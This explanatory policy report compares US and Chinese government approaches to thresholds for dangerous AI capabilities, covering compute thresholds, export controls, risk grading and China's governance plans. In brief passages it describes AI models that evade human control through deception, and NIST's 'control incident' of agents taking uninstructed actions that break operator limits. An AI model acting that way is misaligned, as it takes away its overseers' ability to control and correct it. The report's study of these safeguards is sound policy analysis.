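# US and Chinese government positions on thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

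## What a capability threshold is and which government texts can set one

A capability threshold is a stated level of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, beyond which some action is required. The action can range from notifying a regulator to halting training. These thresholds mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and since 2023 both countries' governments have published orders, plans, rules, standards and diplomatic statements about the models' dangers. Many of these texts name a danger without setting the capability level at which it begins.

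Companies set capability thresholds before governments did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published capability thresholds and that no regulator used any. The US government adopted one in June 2026.

### The four parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has four parts: something to measure, a line, someone who decides whether a case has crossed it, and a consequence. The alcohol limit for drivers has all four. Police measure the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood, and in most US states the limit is 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres. An officer with a testing device, and later a court, decides whether the driver was over it. A driver who was faces a fine, the loss of a licence or jail.

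Lawmakers limit drivers' blood alcohol to reduce crashes, using it as a proxy for danger. They accept that some drivers are dangerous below the limit and a few are steady above it, because alcohol is easy to measure and the same number applies to everyone. AI thresholds involve a similar trade-off between ease of measurement and closeness to harm. Koessler and colleagues rank three possible measures by their distance from harm. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count but far removed from harm. A model's capabilities are closer to harm but harder to measure. An estimate of risk addresses the likelihood and severity of harm directly, but such estimates for AI are still highly unreliable.

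Other industries define their thresholds in terms of risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

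The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) establishes the US threshold. Under it, agencies use a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold, so outsiders cannot know where it lies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but are not required to.

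The hardest part of setting a capability threshold between the United States and China is finding someone to decide whether a model has crossed it, because no authority stands above the two governments to do the testing. Each government would have to judge its own companies' models, accept the other's judgement, or find a measure that both can check.

### The bodies that speak for each state

Several offices in each capital set, apply or announce such lines. On the American side:

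- The White House issues executive orders, national plans and readouts, a readout being a government's own published summary of a meeting.
- The Commerce Department administers export controls and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests models, under voluntary agreements with their developers.
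- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals intelligence agency, and its director decides which models fall under the 2026 order.
- The Treasury shares the work of designing that order's voluntary framework, and leads the creation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

On the Chinese side:

- The Foreign Ministry publishes readouts and China's positions on the international governance of AI.
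- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations and national plans.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including generative AI that companies offer to the public.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts technical standards for AI safety.

CAISI is the American body best placed to compare test methods with China, but it also has the job of resisting foreign rules. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' systems and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

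The new name comes from an order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In American official documents since that date, "SI" means what others call AI and implies no level of capability, although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability.

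### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold uses the amount of calculation that goes into training a model as a proxy for what the model can do. The unit is the operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication, and the count runs over the whole of training. The standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, that the model processes during training. If the developer runs through the same text twice, its tokens count twice. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works backwards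 through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* that the backward pass takes close to twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about four, which brings the total to about six.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26, the figure in the US executive order of 2023. This formula, six times the parameters times the tokens, is a rule of thumb. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. The blogger yashjayswal24 writes in *Transformer Math* that the rule holds while the stretch of text a model handles at once is shorter than about eight times the width of its internal layers. Beyond that, the computation needed to relate tokens to one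 another is too large to ignore. An inspector can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed actually used. Sevilla and colleagues suggest assuming a share of 30% for large language models.

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows roughly how many a training run will use before it starts. A government can therefore ask for notice of a model before it exists, without needing access to it.

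However, the count of training operations is a poor guide to ability. More models cross a fixed threshold every year, whether or not they are dangerous. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the first notable model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less training compute, so a capable model can stay below the threshold. Developers can also copy the abilities of a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, which according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

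Thresholds based on training compute also miss the computation a model does after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers and picks the best. None of the threshold regimes Ansari compared, in the European Union, the United States and Britain, attached any duty to this later computation. Ansari concludes that a compute threshold is useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but insufficient on its own. Koessler and colleagues reached much the same view two years earlier.

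### Capability tests, risk grading, role limits and incident criteria

In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and compare its results with a level they chose beforehand. An uplift test is a variant in which they compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. NIST opened a draft guide to uplift tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for public comment on November 24, 2026. A test can reveal an ability however the model acquired it, so testing also works for a small model copied from a large one.

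A model can be tested only once it exists, and the result covers only the skills that the evaluators thought to test, with the tools they had at the time. A user who later connects the same model to better tools and a persistent memory may get more out of it. A high score also does not by itself amount to harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that the danger also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how capable those people are, and how well society has prepared.

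Risk grading, the usual Chinese approach, sorts AI systems into levels by likely harm and applies stricter handling at the higher levels. Officials can take account of facts that no test of the model would show, such as which sector uses it and how many people depend on it. A model that controls a power grid can therefore rank above a more capable one that writes advertisements. The weakness is that grades rest on judgement. Koessler and colleagues decline to count the risk categories of the EU's AI Act as risk thresholds, because the Act does not define them by likelihood and severity. The same objection applies to any scheme that labels its top level "severe" or "major" without giving a test for it, since two officials acting in good faith can grade the same system differently. Grading by use also works badly for a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet known.

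A role limit restricts which decisions AI may make, regardless of its capabilities. The main example is human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments can agree on a role limit without measuring any model or revealing what their own models can do, so it appeals to rivals. But because it requires no measurement, it gives no warning that models have become more dangerous. It also does not address harm from AI outside the restricted decisions. Compliance is hard to verify from abroad, and a human who approves every machine recommendation within seconds may satisfy the wording.

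Finally, an incident criterion defines the events that one government must report to another. The US–China channel of 2026 still lacks one, but American agencies have written definitions for domestic use. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide for developers from NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight their operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if a hacker plants instructions that turn an agent against its owner, the resulting break-in is not in itself a control incident. The guide also covers near-misses, which presented a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one.

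NIST defines "AI incident" more broadly in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a report about incidents of all kinds. Its definition includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, so the hijacked agent would count. Two governments that agreed to report "AI incidents" without choosing between these definitions would soon disagree about which events they had to report. An incident criterion doesn't require anyone to predict which abilities are dangerous, but except for near-misses it applies only after something has gone wrong, and it works only if a government notices the event and is willing to admit it.

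### How much weight an official text carries

The same statement about dangerous AI has more authority in a regulation than in a press conference. The table ranks official texts from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Whom it commits | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule (statute or regulation) | Companies and individuals, under penalty | Formal amendment or repeal |
| Executive order | US federal agencies | A later order |
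| National plan | The agencies that receive tasks under it | A new plan, or neglect |
| Standards document | Nobody, until a rule or contract refers to it | A revised edition |
| Joint statement | Both governments, politically | A change of course by either |
| Unilateral readout | The government that publishes it | A later readout |
| Spoken remark | The speaker | The next remark |

Some texts don't fit neatly into this ranking. China has mandatory national standards as well as recommended ones, and the mandatory ones belong in the top row. An executive order can place duties on companies where a statute gives the president that power, as the 2023 order did with its reporting requirement, but it can be revoked quickly. Ansari lists the 2023 order as revoked. The June 2026 order expressly bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Plans matter more when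 agencies act on them. NIST traces its work on incidents to the 2025 AI Action Plan, which led to a workshop with more than 400 participants, then a report, and now a planned update of NIST's incident response guidelines.

The weight a government text carries often does not match its precision. For example, the exact American definition of a control incident is in a guide that no company has to follow. A joint statement matters more than its place in the table suggests when the question is what the two governments have agreed, because it is the only kind of text listed whose wording both have accepted.

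Readouts need the most care because each government writes its own, for its own public, and doesn't need the other's consent to the wording. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Semafor's *US China readouts tell two opposing stories* noted that the White House readout covered Chinese investment, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, none of which appeared in the Chinese readout. The Chinese readout included a warning over Taiwan that the White House left out. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the China scholar Jonathan Czin compared the two and asked, "were these guys even in the same conversation?" The two governments' wording had also differed before this summit. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone after their meeting in California, China-US Focus observed that American officials called that meeting "Woodside" and Chinese officials called it "San Francisco".

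A topic that appears in only one government's readout may still have been discussed, so its absence from the other is weak evidence of disagreement. Matching wording is better evidence of agreement, but it doesn't prove that the two governments mean the same thing. Both described the result in Beijing as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* shows that the White House linked the phrase to trade deals and new boards for trade and investment, whereas China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used it to include respect for China's "core interests" and competition within "proper limits". The two governments could differ just as much over the meaning of a phrase such as "AI risk", unless they also agreed on what to measure and where to set the threshold.

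## The US compute threshold of 2023 and its withdrawal

The US government's first threshold for frontier models was based on training compute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no federal agency now enforces that threshold. California law uses the same number, and New York law will from January 1, 2027.

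### The definition and the interim lines

The order describes danger in terms of what a model can do. Its central category, the "dual-use foundation model", covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that learn from broad data, generally without human labels, and work across a wide range of contexts. Such a model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order names three ways in which a model could pose that risk:

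- It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation, which is close to what later texts call loss of control.

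A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities, so a company couldn't avoid the definition by training its chatbot to refuse. But the order didn't define a "high" level of performance or a "substantial" lowering of barriers, so officials could not have used the definition alone to decide which models it covered. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, three interim thresholds applied.

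| What a company had | Interim line for reporting |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order gives no reason, but models of DNA or protein sequences are usually far smaller than general language models, and in 2023 a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them.

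The cluster threshold measures computing speed, while the two model thresholds measure total operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about 39 days at the 30% of full speed that Sevilla and colleagues suggest assuming. Any cluster that had to be reported could therefore produce a reportable model within weeks.

Crossing a threshold only required a developer to report to the government. The report had to cover the developer's current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how the developer protected the training and the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the developer had to report the results of any it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of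 tools to influence events, and self-replication. The order set no pass mark for these tests and did not require a company to wait for approval, so a developer could report alarming results and still release the model.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Under the interim test, a model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's reporting threshold. The US government would therefore have learned of a Chinese company training such a model on rented American computers.

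### Two models measured against the line

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token shows which models the order would have caught. For a model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens, the sum is:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is 20% above the threshold, so the developer would have had to report the model. If the developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 and it would not have had to report, although the two versions would probably perform almost equally well.

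DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about one-thirtieth of the reporting threshold. Even wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters would give only 6 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) of its time, but an American company that built the same model would not have had to report it to the government.

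### From a reporting duty to an export control

The Commerce Department first collected the information through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed replacing the survey with a standing rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company that dropped below the threshold would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

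The proposal settled some details that the order had left open. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the combined step that AI chips mostly perform, as two operations. Without that convention, a developer could have recorded the 1.2 × 10^26 operations of the first example as 6 × 10^25 and stayed below the threshold. The proposal also treated fine-tuning as a form of training. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre.

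Few companies would have had to file. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and wrote that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

On January 13, 2025, a week before the change of president, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attached a much heavier consequence to the same number. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced what became known as the diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken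 10^26 operations or more. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained that officials would presume against a licence for any recipient with headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies. This put the weights of American closed models that met the threshold practically out of reach for Chinese companies.

The control exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone published the weights of a stronger model, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened an American export control by doing so. The reasoning behind the exemptions is sound, since a government gains little by restricting capabilities that anyone can download, but they made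 the control depend on how models' performance compared as well as on how much compute their training used.

The control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US export rules. It restricted possession of the weights but put few limits on using the models. Guidelines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed approved data centre operators to offer customers access to models over the internet. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models when the rule appeared, so no existing model needed a licence.

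### The revocation and its stated reasons

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other orders and memoranda through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The new order's opening section contains objections to diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but no reason specific to AI.

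The White House gave its reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order described the revoked policies as barriers to American innovation, called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. It directed officials to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed that policy. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), criticized Biden's order more sharply, saying that it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development and that its burdensome requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological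 leadership.

Neither document mentions compute, the figure of 10^26 or the three harms. The administration objected to obligations on companies and did not argue that operations were the wrong measure. The Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, shared among some of the richest companies in the world, which is hard to reconcile with calling the reporting duty alone "onerous". The word fits better as a complaint about the whole order, which also covered civil rights, labour and consumer protection, or as a worry that reporting would lead to licensing. The revocation therefore does not show whether the administration would accept a compute threshold that imposed no duty on companies. When it set its own threshold in June 2026, it chose a classified test of capability.

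Epoch AI dates the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 operations to February 2025, the month after the reporting requirement was revoked. The requirement also covered planned training, so the government may have learned of some large runs in advance, but companies' answers to the survey are confidential.

The diffusion rule lasted a few months longer. In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged the commerce secretary to withdraw it, arguing that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hamper American innovation. The department promised a simpler replacement. The complaints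 were again about burden and market share, and most of the debate concerned chips, so the episode provides little evidence about the merits of a 10^26 threshold for model weights.

### What remains in late 2026

The reporting duty is gone, and the proposed rule that would have made it permanent lost its basis when the order was revoked. The weight control is different, because announcing a rescission does not repeal a regulation. After the GAO, the audit office of Congress, ruled on the Commerce Department's decision not to enforce the diffusion rule, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule remained legally effective and that the department could still repeal it through ordinary rulemaking. Pillsbury also noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so a company that ships controlled weights today is relying on a non-enforcement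 policy that could change.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications by the developer. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold. Neither state requires a licence to train or release a model. Crossing the threshold triggers disclosure requirements, as it did under Biden's order, but much of the disclosure is now public.

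The federal government has tried to discourage such state laws. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs agencies to consider making some grants conditional on states either not enacting AI laws that conflict with federal policy or agreeing not to enforce them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The laws will remain in effect unless Congress overrides them, a court strikes them down, or the states repeal or stop enforcing them.

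### The dispute over compute as a measure

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that they are practical. Developers know how many operations a training run will use before it starts, so the Commerce Department could ask about runs planned for the next six months. The threshold also excludes small companies, because only a few organisations can afford 10^26 operations. For large runs, the government could check a company's figures against chip purchases, electricity bills and cluster logs. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute behind the reporting duty, allows the government to inspect records and premises for this purpose.

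Critics can reply that an easy measurement is of little use if it misses dangerous models. Companies can also design models to stay below a known threshold, as in the example of the model that stops at 16 trillion tokens. But the case for a threshold doesn't require perfect accuracy. If developers only have to report models above it, a harmless model that crosses it means little more than paperwork. Dangerous models that stay below the threshold are the bigger problem, and the main objections all concern them.

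Better training methods produce such models. At 30% of top speed, a cluster just large enough to need reporting could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 30 hours. A government can update the threshold, and Biden's order required regular updates, but two trends call for opposite changes. Because training runs keep growing, officials must raise the threshold to keep watching only a few leading companies, but because methods keep improving, they must lower it to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. The Commerce Department expected its updates to limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which suggests the threshold would rise, and the exemption in the diffusion rule could only raise it.

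Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Raising it over time makes sense for an early warning, provided new abilities appear first in the largest training runs. A rising threshold works badly for a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, because the compute needed to reach that level falls over time. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover many harmless models, and a threshold of 10^25 would still have missed DeepSeek-V3.

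Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because it can give a model new skills while adding little to the count. Lawmakers have responded by counting later training too, as California does, which stops a company from splitting one large run into several smaller ones. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could still gain a new skill from another 1% and stay far below the line. Allowances based on compute can also be generous. The diffusion rule let approved data centre operators fine-tune a controlled model in places where they could not train one, as long as this took no more than 25% of the original operations. For a model at the line, that is 2.5 × 10^25, over seven times the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. The 2023 definition was better here because it covered models that someone could "easily" modify to be dangerous, but applying it would have required a capability test.

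Heavy computation at run time is the hardest objection to answer by adjusting how training compute is counted, because the same model may be safe when run with little computation and dangerous when run with a lot. Regulators could also monitor hardware. The 2023 reporting threshold for computing clusters was based on training capacity, but much of the same equipment can run finished models, so the reports would have shown who could run a model on a very large scale. They would not have shown what anyone was running, and they would have missed a user who rented a modest number of chips for a long time.

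## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and 2025 Action Plan

China's two main statements on international rules for AI are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. In both, China proposes sorting AI systems by risk and testing them, but neither text contains a capability threshold. Both are proposals to other governments and are not binding on any country, including China.

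President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on October 18, 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting about China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Twelve days later, President Biden signed the order containing the American compute threshold. The Initiative is still current policy. The Government of China submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, as *Contribution by China* (2025).

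### What the 2023 Initiative proposes

The official English version of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has eleven proposals. In the fifth, which comes closest to a threshold, China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management". The Chinese term behind the second phrase, 分类分级, means sorting systems by kind, for example by the sector that uses them, and ranking them by level. The Initiative doesn't give the number of levels or describe any of them.

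The Chinese original, the ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is less definite about how testing relates to risk levels. Its phrase 风险等级测试评估体系 literally means "risk-level testing and assessment system", with no equivalent of the English version's "based on". In the English version, the risk level seems to come first and determine how officials test a system. The Chinese could equally mean that testers examine a system to find out its risk level. This second reading is closer to a capability threshold, because a test result would decide how strictly officials treat a model. Under the first reading, a powerful model with a harmless-looking use might never face a demanding test.

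The same proposal makes developers responsible for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Because of the word "always", the requirement applies to weak systems as well as strong ones, with no capability threshold. But the Initiative doesn't define control, so one developer could claim to comply because it can switch a system off, and another because a person approves every important action. China also asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible with military AI, but it doesn't rule out any use.

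The fourth proposal is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as barriers and supply chain disruption caused by technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The proposal names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before Xi's speech.

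The Chinese and English versions differ in substance on this point. In the Chinese version, China objects to "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and to "maliciously" cutting the supply chain. The English version omits the word both times. Under the Chinese wording, a government could defend an export control by arguing that it acted for safety and without malice. The English wording leaves less room for that defence. On sovereignty, both versions require anyone who provides AI products or services abroad to obey local law, but only the Chinese version adds that providers should accept the jurisdiction of that law (接受他国法律管辖).

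In the fourth proposal, China objects to what governments do with a threshold, largely regardless of what it measures. China lost nothing while the American threshold of 10^26 operations only triggered reports to the US government. The threshold became the kind of barrier China opposes once the Commerce Department used it to control exports of model weights.

### The safety article of the 2025 Action Plan

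Premier Li Qiang announced the Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI plan. ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, describes the plan as building on the 2023 Initiative in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). On July 30, China's representative sent the plan to the UN Secretary-General with a letter, titled *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025) in the UN's Spanish edition. The UN circulated both to every member state, but this doesn't mean that any of them approved the plan.

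Of the thirteen articles in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), only Article 10 is mainly about safety. The table compares its central proposals with what a threshold would have to specify.

| Proposal in Article 10 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Timely risk assessment, with targeted prevention and response | Which risks, how soon, and who assesses them |
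| A "widely recognized safety governance framework" | Whose recognition it needs, and whether it binds anyone |
| "Categorized and tiered management approaches" | How many tiers, and where one ends and the next begins |
| A system for testing and evaluating risk | Which abilities to test, and which result counts as dangerous |
| Sharing information about safety risks and threats, and developing emergency response | Which events to report, to whom, and how quickly |

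The rest of the article covers training data security, research spending, secure development standards, interpretable models, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, and platforms for sharing good practice.

Article 10 uses risk as its measure but sets no threshold, does not say who would decide whether a system has crossed one, and specifies no consequence for crossing it. It also names no dangerous capabilities, whereas Biden's order named three. The word "threshold" occurs only once in the English text, in Article 5, where China wants to "lower the thresholds of technological innovation and application", meaning the barriers to entry.

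China proposed to "carry out" tiered management in the 2023 Initiative but only to "explore" it in the 2025 Action Plan. The wording on testing became slightly firmer, changing from promoting the establishment of a testing system to building one. The Action Plan omits the Initiative's sentence about AI always remaining under human control and has only general references to "controllability" in its introduction.

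Liu Dian (2025), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, defends the tiered approach in *A new paradigm*. Liu contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all regulations" and argues that it suits a technology as complex and varied as AI. This is a fair argument against applying a single threshold to every system, but a tiered scheme still needs thresholds. With three tiers, for example, officials need to know where the two boundaries lie before they can place a system.

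Two proposals outside Article 10 also bear on thresholds. In Article 8, China supports more dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for international ones such as the International Organization for Standardization, which could eventually produce common test methods. Article 12 includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries could accept each other's test results. This would partly make up for the lack of an authority above the two governments to do the testing. However, China lists these platforms, along with joint laboratories and training courses, as ways for leading AI countries to help developing ones, and does not propose them as an arrangement between itself and the United States. Mutual recognition would also require the two governments to agree on what a test measures, and they could still disagree about which results are too dangerous.

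### China's conditions for a common rule

Both texts mention sovereignty, development, the UN and help for poorer countries, and Chinese negotiators will probably raise these subjects. Neither text formally lists the terms on which China would accept an international rule.

China's emphasis on sovereignty affects who would apply a threshold. The Initiative calls for international consensus that fully respects differences in countries' policies and practices. Article 11 of the Action Plan calls for global digital governance that respects national sovereignty and "developmental differences". Both are much more compatible with a rule that each government applies to its own companies than with one that relies on foreign inspectors.

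The condition on development affects which requirements China could accept for models that cross a threshold. China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and claims an equal right for countries to develop AI as well as use it. A rule that stopped training beyond a certain capability would preserve the lead of any country whose companies had already passed that point, unless those companies had to give up the models. China could cite the Initiative to reject such a rule, even if it agreed that the capability was dangerous. A duty to test or report would be easier to accept, because a country that is behind could comply and continue to catch up.

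China also wants the UN to be the "main channel" for digital governance. In the Initiative, it supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. In the Action Plan, it backs a UN scientific panel on AI and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, open to all 193 member states, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. A forum of that size can give a rule legitimacy, but negotiating test scores there for models that a handful of companies build is slow. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan prevents China from agreeing on a threshold with the United States before taking it to the UN.

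The Action Plan gives more space to helping poorer countries, through infrastructure, shared data, training and joint laboratories, than to safety. Few of these countries have frontier models to restrict, so the condition that they receive help has little influence on where a threshold should lie. It matters more for what China would want in exchange for wide support. Chinese analysts connect this help to the dispute over export controls. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that AI governance should deliver global public goods and should not be an instrument of "technological containment".

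### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the speech that accompanied the Action Plan, Li Qiang also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), tentatively based in Shanghai, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on July 31, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not joined.

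China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the organisation had 38 founding members, and that China was the first to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running (quoted in Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), so it still needed two more.

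One of the agreement's four purposes, according to Magliveras's article-by-article review, is to address the risks of AI jointly and promote safe and trustworthy systems. WAICO's functions include matching supply and demand among members, building AI capacity, supporting open-source development, and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. The agreement doesn't list setting capability thresholds, testing models or collecting incident reports among them. Members could later use the work on rules and standards to draft a threshold, but Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian matters, which excludes AI in nuclear command. The threshold also wouldn't bind the American companies that build many of the strongest models.

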